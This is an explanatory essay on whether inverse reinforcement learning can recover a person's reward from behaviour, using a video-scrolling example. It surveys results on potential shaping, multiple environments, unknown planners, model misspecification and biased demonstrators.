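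Observing someone under different transition probabilities helps resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result by Rolland and colleagues that two environments with the same *n* states can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the potential-shaping directions of the two environments have a combined rank of 2*n* − 1. The ordinary app and the version that closes itself after half of all videos meet this condition, which is why the person who enjoys the feed and the person who hates leaving behave differently in the second. Rawat and Rust describe a related proof that sufficiently different environments allow predictions to transfer even if the reward remains partly unknown. But to tell how many more videos the person would like, the observer also needs at least one environment where the allowance doesn't limit them.

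All these comparisons assume that changing one factor leaves the other unchanged, which is easier to ensure in a grid world than in real life. For example, a person whose employer expects quick replies may close the app sooner on holiday because they no longer have to reply quickly, or because they have better things to do.

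## Whether behaviour can separate reward from irrationality

Suppose the observer has ruled out hidden limits, so the scroller could have stopped after any of the 100 videos. Many rewards could still explain the log. Even if the person plans well, their choices depend on both what a video gives them now and what they expect from staying in the app. If the observer doesn't know how the person plans, any reward is consistent with the log. Watching the person in other environments can separate present reward from future value, but it may not help separate their goals from their mistakes.

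### Present reward and future value

Potential shaping is what makes the reward ambiguous for someone who plans well. Pick any number η(*s*) for each state and change the reward to

r̃(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + η(*s*) − γE[η(*s′*)]

Shaping adds η(*s*) to the reward for acting in a state and subtracts γη(*s′*) for the state that follows. Acting in that next state adds η(*s′*), which discounting reduces to γη(*s′*), so the two amounts cancel. Over a whole trajectory only the η of the starting state remains, so every plan from that state gains the same amount and behaviour doesn't change. Kang gives the corresponding argument for the Boltzmann rule. Shaping adds η(*s*) to the value of every action in a state, which multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

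With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward consists of *nk* numbers, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the *n* missing numbers are the values of the states. They prove that, for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, the observer can choose the state values V freely. With β = 1, the only reward that then fits is ln π(*a*|*s*) plus the shaping term above, with V in place of η.

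Setting V to zero everywhere leaves r(*s*, *a*) = ln π(*a*|*s*), so the logarithm of any observed policy is a reward that fits it. Under this reward, no state is worth more than any other, so the person has no reason to plan ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods tacitly assume such a person. If the person plans ahead, ln π(*a*|*s*) equals Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), the advantage of an action over the value of the state. This advantage already includes future rewards, and Kang warns against reading it as an immediate reward.

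The log-policy reward also doesn't help predict how behaviour would change in a new environment. Under this reward, every state is worth zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so it predicts the same choices in any environment with the same states and actions, just as a copy of the observed behaviour would.

The table gives three rewards that fit the scroller's log equally well when γ = 0.9 and being outside the app is worth 0. The first two come from the previous section. One is the log-policy reward, which describes someone who hates leaving the app, and the other describes someone who mildly enjoys the feed. The third describes someone who enjoys the videos more and gets a large one-off pleasure from putting the phone down. The last three columns show how often each person would continue scrolling after a change.

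| Reward of continuing | Reward of stopping | Observed app | Notifications undo half of all stops | Less patient person (γ = 0.5) | Last choice before a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.105 | −2.303 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.125 | 0 | 90% | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| 0.895 | 7.697 | 90% | 53% | 5% | 0.1% |

### Observations that settle the future value

Each change in the table would reveal which reward is right. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the same reward drives behaviour in two environments that differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In the version with notifications, each value of η gives a different rate of continuing, so an observer who saw 83 per cent would infer η ≈ 2.30 and recover the second row.

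*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) made "differ enough" precise with the rank test described earlier. It showed that the test is necessary as well as sufficient, and extended it to three or more experts. It also covered two people in the same environment who share a reward, but one of whom has a lower discount factor and so plans over a shorter horizon. This works if the actions lead to sufficiently different places, as "next video" and "stop" do. Such a pair is hard to find in practice, because an observer would have to know both discount factors and have some reason, other than the behaviour itself, to think that the two enjoy the feed equally.

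A single environment can be enough if the task ends at a known time. Cao and colleagues prove that the way behaviour changes as a deadline approaches determines the reward, under certain conditions on how the person can move between states. The observer must also know what each final state is worth, and the rewards must not change over time. Suppose the scroller is waiting for a train that leaves whatever they do. At the last choice before it arrives, they have no future to plan for, so the log odds of continuing equal the difference between the two immediate rewards. This is why the three rows of the table differ so sharply in the last column.

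Other remedies use assumptions instead of more observations. If we assume the reward depends only on whether the person is in the app, and not on what they do there, one environment is again enough. We can then infer from the scroller's log that being in the app is worth 0.139 more per step than being out of it. But this assumption rules out the first row, because it doesn't allow the moment of leaving to be unpleasant. Adversarial IRL makes the same assumption, and Kang shows that it also needs deterministic transitions, good coverage of the possible moves and training that reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

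Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit. That is true of the observed environment. But for the scroller, fixing the reward for stopping at 0 selects the second row, and fixing it at −2.303 selects the first. The two rows lead to different forecasts once notifications start, and we can't tell from the log which value is right.

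Environments that differ only slightly pass the test in theory but are nearly useless in practice. If notifications undid 1 per cent of stops instead of half, the predicted rate of continuing would be 89.9 per cent in the second row and 90 per cent in the first. Distinguishing those rates would take several hundred thousand choices. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are close to degenerate. Because tiny errors can also change a matrix's rank, Rolland and colleagues derived a separate condition for cases where the observer knows the transition probabilities only approximately.

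However many environments we observe someone in, we can't fully identify their reward if part of the state changes independently of their actions and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove this for what economists call exogenous variables, such as the weather or the stock market. For the scroller, the time of night is such a variable. Adding 5 to the reward for each step after midnight, whatever the person does, leaves their choices the same however the app works. This doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, but an observer can't tell from the person's choices whether they are better off at midnight than at noon.

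### Choosing which environments to observe

Some environments reveal much more than others, so an observer who can collect only a limited number of demonstrations should choose environments carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing them. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper proves that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds, and that after the initial phase this rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are.

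In simulated mazes with three goals, actively choosing the mazes from the start achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The method often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. The simulated expert wandered evenly in these, which showed that no reachable square was better than another.

Villin and colleagues also learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set: one where all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and one where some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

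| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an initial round | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helped most when some environments differed more than others. The last two rows matter more for the scroller. A reward inferred from one environment did worse in new environments than simply copying the behaviour, although transfer is the main reason to infer a reward. IRL did better only with several environments. Villin and colleagues prove that even then, a bias remains in any new environment that depends on parts of the reward that none of the observed environments reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

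Their guarantees assume that the expert follows the Boltzmann rule with a rationality coefficient known to the learner. If the expert doesn't, the loss grows in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is. The loss is then small for a skilled driver who occasionally slips, but in the scroller's case the observer is still trying to find out how large the error is.

### A known bias can hide the goal

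Even if we know how a person plans, their behaviour in one environment may not reveal what they would want if they planned better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, while going home is worth 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

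Such a person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. Someone who sticks to the original plan, whom Skalse and Abate call "resolute", joins and exercises. A naive person joins but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals, so under it all three would behave identically.

A second naive person values owning a membership at 1, exercising at −1 and the benefit at nothing. For both people, joining comes out 1 better than going home, and exercising comes out 1 worse. If they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, both join 73 per cent of the time and, having joined, exercise 27 per cent of the time. The first person wants to get fit but keeps failing. Without discounting, their best plan is to join and exercise, which is worth 13. The second person likes having a membership, and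 their best plan is to join and go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. Whatever the true reward is, some other reward produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic discounter but a different best policy for an exponential one. The only exception is when both discount the first step by the same factor. They conclude that IRL alone can't adequately describe the preferences of such people. That is right if the observer sees only one environment, but seeing the same people in another could still help. If the benefit of exercising came at once, the first person would gain 14 by exercising and the second would still lose 1, so only the first would exercise. The observer can infer this difference in rewards only by knowing how both people discount.

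### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the person's planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. They describe a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *p* is the planner and *R* is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. The observer knows the person's complete policy π and how the environment works, so further watching would add nothing. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

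The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The planner that ignores its input and always returns π proves this. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward. Observing π therefore rules out no reward, and rules out only the planners that can't produce π.

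The Boltzmann rule gives a less contrived example of this ambiguity than planners that ignore their input, because behaviour determines only the product of β and the preference gap. With β = 1 and a gap of 2.20, the scroller prefers the videos and usually keeps watching. With β = −1 and a gap of −2.20, the scroller prefers to stop but usually keeps watching anyway. The product is 2.20 in both cases, so both predict 90 continuations in 100 choices. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this by defining the negative of a planner as (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, then so does (−*p*, −*R*).

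A machine that acts on a wrong inference about a person's reward and irrationality can do great harm. The regret of a policy is the best value achievable under the true reward minus the value the policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

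If *R* is the reward under which the best and worst policies differ most in value, the machine's regret under *R* and its regret under −*R* add up to that difference, because the value of its own policy cancels. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half the difference or more. For example, a machine might have to decide whether to keep the scroller's feed running, when the outcomes can be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always keeps the feed running, or always closes it, it could lose 2. If it tosses a coin, it can lose at most 1 on average. Without assumptions about the planner, it can't use the log to improve on the coin.

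### Why new environments may not help

New environments ruled out the log-policy reward because its predictions there were false. They can rule out many wrong planners in the same way. For example, the morning offer to lock the app would distinguish a hyperbolic discounter from an enthusiast. But (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) predict the same behaviour in every environment, because the two minus signs cancel. An observer could also record the environment as part of the state and treat everything the person ever does as one large policy. The first theorem then applies to that policy, so every reward is again compatible with the person's behaviour.

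An observer could try to break the tie by offering the scroller a payment worth 1 for stopping. If β = 1, the preference gap falls from 2.20 to 1.20 and the scroller continues 77 per cent of the time. If β = −1 and the scroller likes money, the gap goes from −2.20 to −3.20, and the payment raises the rate of continuing to 96 per cent. But a scroller with β = −1 who dislikes money would also continue 77 per cent of the time, because the gap would shrink to −1.20. The experiment therefore separates the two values of β only if the observer already assumes that people like being paid and that they plan in the same way about money as about videos. Most people would grant the first assumption, but it doesn't come from the data.

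Even for an agent known to be optimal, behaviour in one environment may not determine behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows what an AI system is maximising but not what it believes about causes. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. Two models of the world match all the data on both treatments but give different predictions for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. For these patients, the two treatments succeed 20 and 80 per cent of the time under one model, and 80 and 40 per cent under the other, so the AI's choice depends on which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues also derive exact conditions under which an observer can rule out some decisions in a new environment.

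### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

The main result of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* is that scientists' usual method of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data doesn't work for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three pairs that fit any policy. The table applies them to a person who always continues.

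| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | 0 for everything | They want nothing and scroll anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want exactly what they do |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate exactly what they do |

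The second pair is the equivalent of the log-policy reward for someone who always makes the same choice in the same situation. All three pairs are absurd as accounts of a human being, but they are very short. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table is the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length.

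Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic planner-reward pair must be longer, because it has to contain information that can't be inferred from the policy. It must record how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair must also specify what counts as a mistake, even where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments in which people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational.

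This last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and accept that they can't define a "reasonable" pair formally, because a definition would nearly solve the problem. In the NIPS reviews of the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer objected that the paper assumed the extra complexity without justifying it, and that its unspecified constants might be too large for the theorems to mean much. The same reviewer expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading a reply. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment involving people.

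The constants matter because complexity depends on the programming language. In a language where the symbol 0 stands for the true account of human psychology, that account would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take only a short program. But even a short program can strongly affect which explanation is favoured, because under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves an explanation's probability. If writing "minimise the opposite" takes ten bits more than "maximise", the prior makes it 1,024 times as probable that a person seeks their goals as that they flee them.

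The objection shows that a simplicity prior might happen to favour the right sign, but not that the prior reflects anything about the person. The ten bits come from the vocabulary of the language, and a language with a shorter word for "minimise" than for "maximise" would reverse the odds. The argument about signs also holds without the conjecture, because even if a realistic pair turned out to be the simplest of all, its negative would be nearly as simple.

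Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same kind of pairs remain if the measure also counts running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because one half of each pair in the table is trivial. Requiring both halves to be equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but the observer could construct others by using one trick in some states and another in the rest.

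### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Someone who sees a friend scrolling at two in the morning before an exam doesn't conclude that the friend hates everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", which are premises about which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They compare this to David Hume's argument that descriptions of what is don't imply what ought to be.

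Such assumptions are usable when observers agree on them, though they may still be wrong. A designer could build widely shared judgements into an algorithm and get answers that most people would recognise. The assumptions help least where people disagree, such as over whether watching two hours of videos after work is a mistake.

Looking inside a person's head would still require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, having judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be romantically interested in him and want to flatter him by losing, having judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. An observer who could read the procedure in her head could distinguish them by checking whether she calculated card odds or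 assessed Bob's manner. But the observer would first have to know which of her brain processes represents the cards and which represents Bob, and interpreting those processes raises the same kind of problem.

A more practical reply is that the observer needs only a mild prior in favour of near-rational planners. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call one version of this idea promising. It also has experimental support, since Shah and colleagues' algorithm recovered most of the simulated reward when it started from a near-optimal planner and almost none when it didn't. The prior handles the negative β easily. If the observer assigns a probability of one in a million to the possibility that a person systematically defeats their own goals, that probability stays the same however much data arrives.

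The same stability is a weakness when the rival explanations are both plausible. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, notes that explanations that predict identical behaviour "never change their relative probabilities". Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a scroller enjoys the feed and a 20 per cent chance that impulses override the scroller's wish to stop. Both explanations predict that the scroller will continue nine times out of ten. If the log records only these choices and each is independent of the last, the probabilities will still be 80 and 20 after a million videos. A prior towards rationality is reasonable for pilots and taxi drivers, whose competence is not in doubt, but for the scroller it decides the disputed question before any behaviour is observed.

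The post compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can ignore the difference because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, but a machine will act differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. On one account, they would rather not need the coffee, and a helpful machine would wean them off it. On another, they are mistaken to avoid heroin, since they would want it once they had tried it. Both accounts fit everything the person has done. Almost everyone rejects the second because of their beliefs about what is good for people, which can't be found in a record of the person's choices.

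## What a wrong model of the person costs

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone how a person plans, so they have to assume a model of the person's planning, and that model will always be somewhat wrong. Better psychology would steadily improve the inference if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward, but no realistic amount of psychology would be enough if a tiny error could reverse the inferred preference. Researchers have proved results of both kinds, under different assumptions about what counts as a small error.

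### A quirk too small to notice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare the planner the observer assumes with the one the person uses. They measure how far the two differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the planners agree on the probability of every action. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

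Their first result is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed planner and any finite record of behaviour, there are planners arbitrarily close to the assumed one that make the recorded actions the person's most likely ones, yet lead the observer to a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person makes a single choice of a number between 0 and 1, which could be the share of a video they watch. A parameter θ describes their preference, with values near 1 meaning they prefer to watch to the end and values near 0 meaning they prefer to leave at once. The observer sees them watch one video almost to the end, applies the Boltzmann rule and infers a θ near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but this person has a weakness for stopping at almost exactly that point, a billion times stronger than the rule predicts. Because the weakness covers such a narrow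 range of stopping points, the Boltzmann rule and an accurate model of this person still give nearly the same probabilities overall.

Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. Someone with this quirk would rarely produce that record, and most of their other choices would fall outside the band.

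### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result gives a limit on the error:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the planners

The average divergence covers the states that the person visits, at their true reward. The limit requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least *c*. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as that reward rises further. The inferred reward can't fit the behaviour better than the person's real planner does, so it fits better than the true reward by at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, a reward far from the best fit must fit much worse, so the true reward can't be far from the inferred one.

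Suppose the observer of the scroller assumes one-step choices, β = 1 and a preference gap between −3 and 3, which makes *c* about 0.045. The scroller's true gap is 1.73. Under the Boltzmann rule, the scroller would continue 85 per cent of the time, but a slight habit raises the actual rate to 90 per cent. The divergence is 0.011, so the inferred gap can be wrong by at most 0.69. The observer infers a gap of 2.20, an error of 0.46.

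Suppose the scroller's reward for stopping is 2.20 higher than for continuing, but they continue on impulse nine times out of ten. The divergence is then 1.76 and the limit on the error is 8.8, which exceeds the width of the whole range from −3 to 3. The guarantee is useful only if the assumed planner, given the true reward, already predicts behaviour almost correctly, and whether it does so for the scroller is in dispute.

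Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 3.6, twice that of the impulsive scroller.

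The experiments were more encouraging than the formula, because the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the planners. In simulated grids, Hong and colleagues inferred how much a distant goal was worth to people who underestimated their chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In the game Lunar Lander, they inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

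They also recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. Like those in Reddy and colleagues' study, the players seemed not to allow for gravity, and they tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, and the researchers improved the model by moving it straight towards the right answer. Someone who adds a plausible bias to a model of scrolling can't be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

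### Which mistakes the standard planners tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward by the decisions it supports. Their weaker criterion requires the inferred and true rewards to make the same policies optimal, and their stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. A mistake in the planner model is tolerable if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward still always meets the chosen criterion.

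A wrong β passes the stronger test. Assuming β = 0.5 instead of 1 doubles every inferred reward but does not change the order of the policies. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only kind of mistake that passes.

The weaker test is much easier to pass. The Boltzmann model passes it for anyone who has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best one, whatever process produces the exact frequencies. The impulsive scroller doesn't meet this condition, because their most frequent action is the worse one. People who follow maximum causal entropy can also fail it, since they value having a choice. With γ = 0.9 and videos worth 0.1 less than the alternative, such a person still continues 78 per cent of the time. A model that assumes perfect optimality doesn't allow for any mistakes.

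None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. For example, a scroller with a discount factor γ of 0.9 might get a reward of 1.895 from each video and a one-off reward of 17.697 from putting the phone down. If they follow the maximum causal entropy model, they continue nine times out of ten. Continuing for ever is worth 18.95, more than stopping at once. An observer who knows the reward of stopping but assumes γ = 0.91 infers from this behaviour that each video is worth 1.695. If a machine later plans with that reward and the correct discount factor, continuing for ever is worth only 16.95, less than stopping, so the machine stops at once.

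A nearly correct discount factor (γ) does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate, who had expected in 2022 that it would give one, proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between two rewards by removing the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then scaling the remainders to the same size and comparing them. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. For any error in γ or in the transition probabilities, however small, some true reward leads to an inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from it.

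Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. In the example above, the inferred reward of a video is wrong by only 0.2. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide, and do not establish how often the curvature condition holds.

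Skalse and Abate's own measure has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much is at stake. Someone with a gap of 0.01 continues 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with a gap of −0.01 does so 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer who confuses them makes the largest possible error by this measure, although acting on the wrong answer loses the person only 0.01 per choice. Skalse and Abate use such small changes in behaviour to show that no continuous planner model, including the Boltzmann rule, is safe from slight errors in the observed policy.

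These are also worst-case results, so a single badly behaved reward is enough to break a guarantee. If the scroller's rewards are 0.125 for a video and 0 for stopping, assuming γ = 0.91 changes the inferred reward for a video to 0.102 but doesn't change the ranking. Skalse and Abate accept that an observer who can rule out awkward rewards in advance may escape some of the negative results. The danger is greatest when large future rewards nearly cancel, because a small mistake about discounting then determines which side is larger.

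### Biases that reveal more than good planning

A perfect planner's behaviour can reveal little about what they want, since someone who always continues doesn't show how much they like the videos. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested whether biased people reveal more when the observer knows the bias. It used simulated people because nobody could check a reward inferred from a real person against the true one.

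Each simulated bias changed one part of the Bellman equation. Some simulated people chose with Boltzmann noise. Others overestimated or underestimated their control over chance events, were too optimistic or pessimistic, felt losses more strongly than gains, or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. The rest were short-sighted because they had a low discount factor, planned only a few steps ahead, or discounted hyperbolically.

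The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states each and 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues calculated the probability that a correctly informed observer would assign to the true reward after watching up to 30 actions. Every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with a perfectly rational person. Results in a small grid were similar.

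A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge into traffic, and an observer wants to know which of four rewards the driver has, each with a different weight on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever reward they had, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward from their behaviour. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed and left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. From watching them, the observer got about half the information needed to identify the reward.

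Noise in a person's choices can help for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues prove that in some choices between two actions, a rational person reveals nothing about which of many rewards they have, while a Boltzmann person reveals it completely, because only the Boltzmann person makes occasional slips, which show how strong the preference is.

These gains disappear if the observer gets the planner wrong. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, the inference was often so poor that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. The scroller example shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to gaps of 2.20 and −2.20, and assumes β = 1. After 90 continuations and 10 stops, the odds on enjoyment are about 10⁷⁶ to 1. If impulse was behind the continuations, the observer is now almost certain of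 something false.

An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of this damage. In many cases, Chan and colleagues got much better results from assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength than from assuming Boltzmann rationality. They even did better when they confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon, though the observer still has to know that the person is short-sighted. These results are consistent with the worst-case theorems, because the simulations averaged over particular rewards and environments.

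### Guessing how rational someone is

With only a few demonstrations, a wrong β can affect more than the scale of the reward, because β also determines how much the observer learns from each choice. Suppose a person with β = 1 prefers one option by 1, so they choose the other option 27 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with equal odds on a gap of 1 and a gap of −1 sees one of these slips. If the observer assumes β = 5, the odds become 148 to 1 in favour of the wrong preference. If the observer assumes β = 0.5, they become only 1.6 to 1.

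Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a new Bayesian method, QVIRL. It estimates a range of plausible values for each action and derives the rewards from them, so it doesn't have to solve the MDP again for every candidate reward. This made it the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from the raw screen images of Atari games.

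For the test, Bajgar and colleagues returned to small grids and simulated people with four values of β, the measure of rationality, ranging from random to near-perfect choice. They ran the method with every combination of true and assumed β, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when the assumed β was lower than the true one. With more demonstrations, it became more important to assume the correct β. Overall, they found it safer to underestimate rationality slightly than to overestimate it.

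Underestimating β makes the observer slower to draw conclusions, which loses some information if the person is competent. The test measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, not how accurate the reward was, so it supports the advice mainly for machines that learn to act from demonstrations. The simulated people also all followed the Boltzmann rule, so none had a consistent bias, and a low β gives little protection against that kind of error. If the observer of the impulsive scroller halves β to 0.5, the odds in favour of enjoyment after 100 choices only fall from 10⁷⁶:1 to 10³⁸:1.

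### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can avoid assuming a particular pattern of errors by assuming only a limit on their total cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach. For each person the observer declares a bound ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, then keeps every reward that satisfies

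best achievable reward − reward the person achieves ≤ ε

If several people have the same reward, the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy all their bounds. Each condition is linear, so a standard linear program can search the set.

To fix the scale, the method requires rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. In a one-step version of the scroller's choice, the gap then lies between −1 and 1. If continuing is better, the 10 stops lower the average reward by 0.1 times the gap. If stopping is better, the 90 continuations lower it by 0.9 times the gap's size.

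| Declared bound ε | Gaps that fit | Largest gap that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | −0.11 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The set contains both positive and negative values for any positive bound, so the method doesn't create false certainty about the scroller. To allow for someone who strongly prefers to stop, the observer has to declare a bound of 0.90, and at that bound the log can't be used to rule out any value.

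The method works best when people make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues prove that adding a person's behaviour never enlarges the set of possible rewards, provided that the declared bounds are correct. They also show that several poor demonstrators can be enough to recover rewards for which the best policy is optimal, if together their behaviour covers enough of the options. In a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each simulated person knew only one shortcut. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method kept rewarding the most common routes. The new method also did better when a language model learned to use arithmetic tools from five demonstrators who each knew one tool.

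This caution has two drawbacks. First, somebody has to know the bounds. When nobody does, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune, but a platform could tune them only against some other measure of what people want. Second, a machine that has to act still needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The proposed rule picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. If the baseline chooses at random, the rule selects the largest gap in each row of the table. The observer then concludes again that the scroller likes the feed, because the rule assumes that scrolling is better than choosing at random.

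Pooling data from many people wouldn't necessarily help either. The simulated walkers had different gaps in their knowledge, so each could supply what another lacked. But if a thousand people all scroll for too long for the same reason, none of them shows what a better evening would look like.

### When a crude noise model is the better choice

The Boltzmann rule is a good default when people do the best thing more often than any other and the observer doesn't know in which direction they err. Both conditions usually hold for drivers with a destination. In such cases, a more elaborate model adds parameters the data can't determine and may add the wrong bias, as when an observer mistakes a student's planning fallacy for a love of writing at night. With only a few demonstrations, it makes sense to start with a low β.

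The rule can also be good enough for imitation, where the inferred reward needn't match the demonstrator's intentions, as Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For example, a platform may only want to predict whether someone will watch the next video. If it also uses the inferred reward to decide whether autoplay is good for that person, it needs a more accurate model of how they turn preferences into choices.

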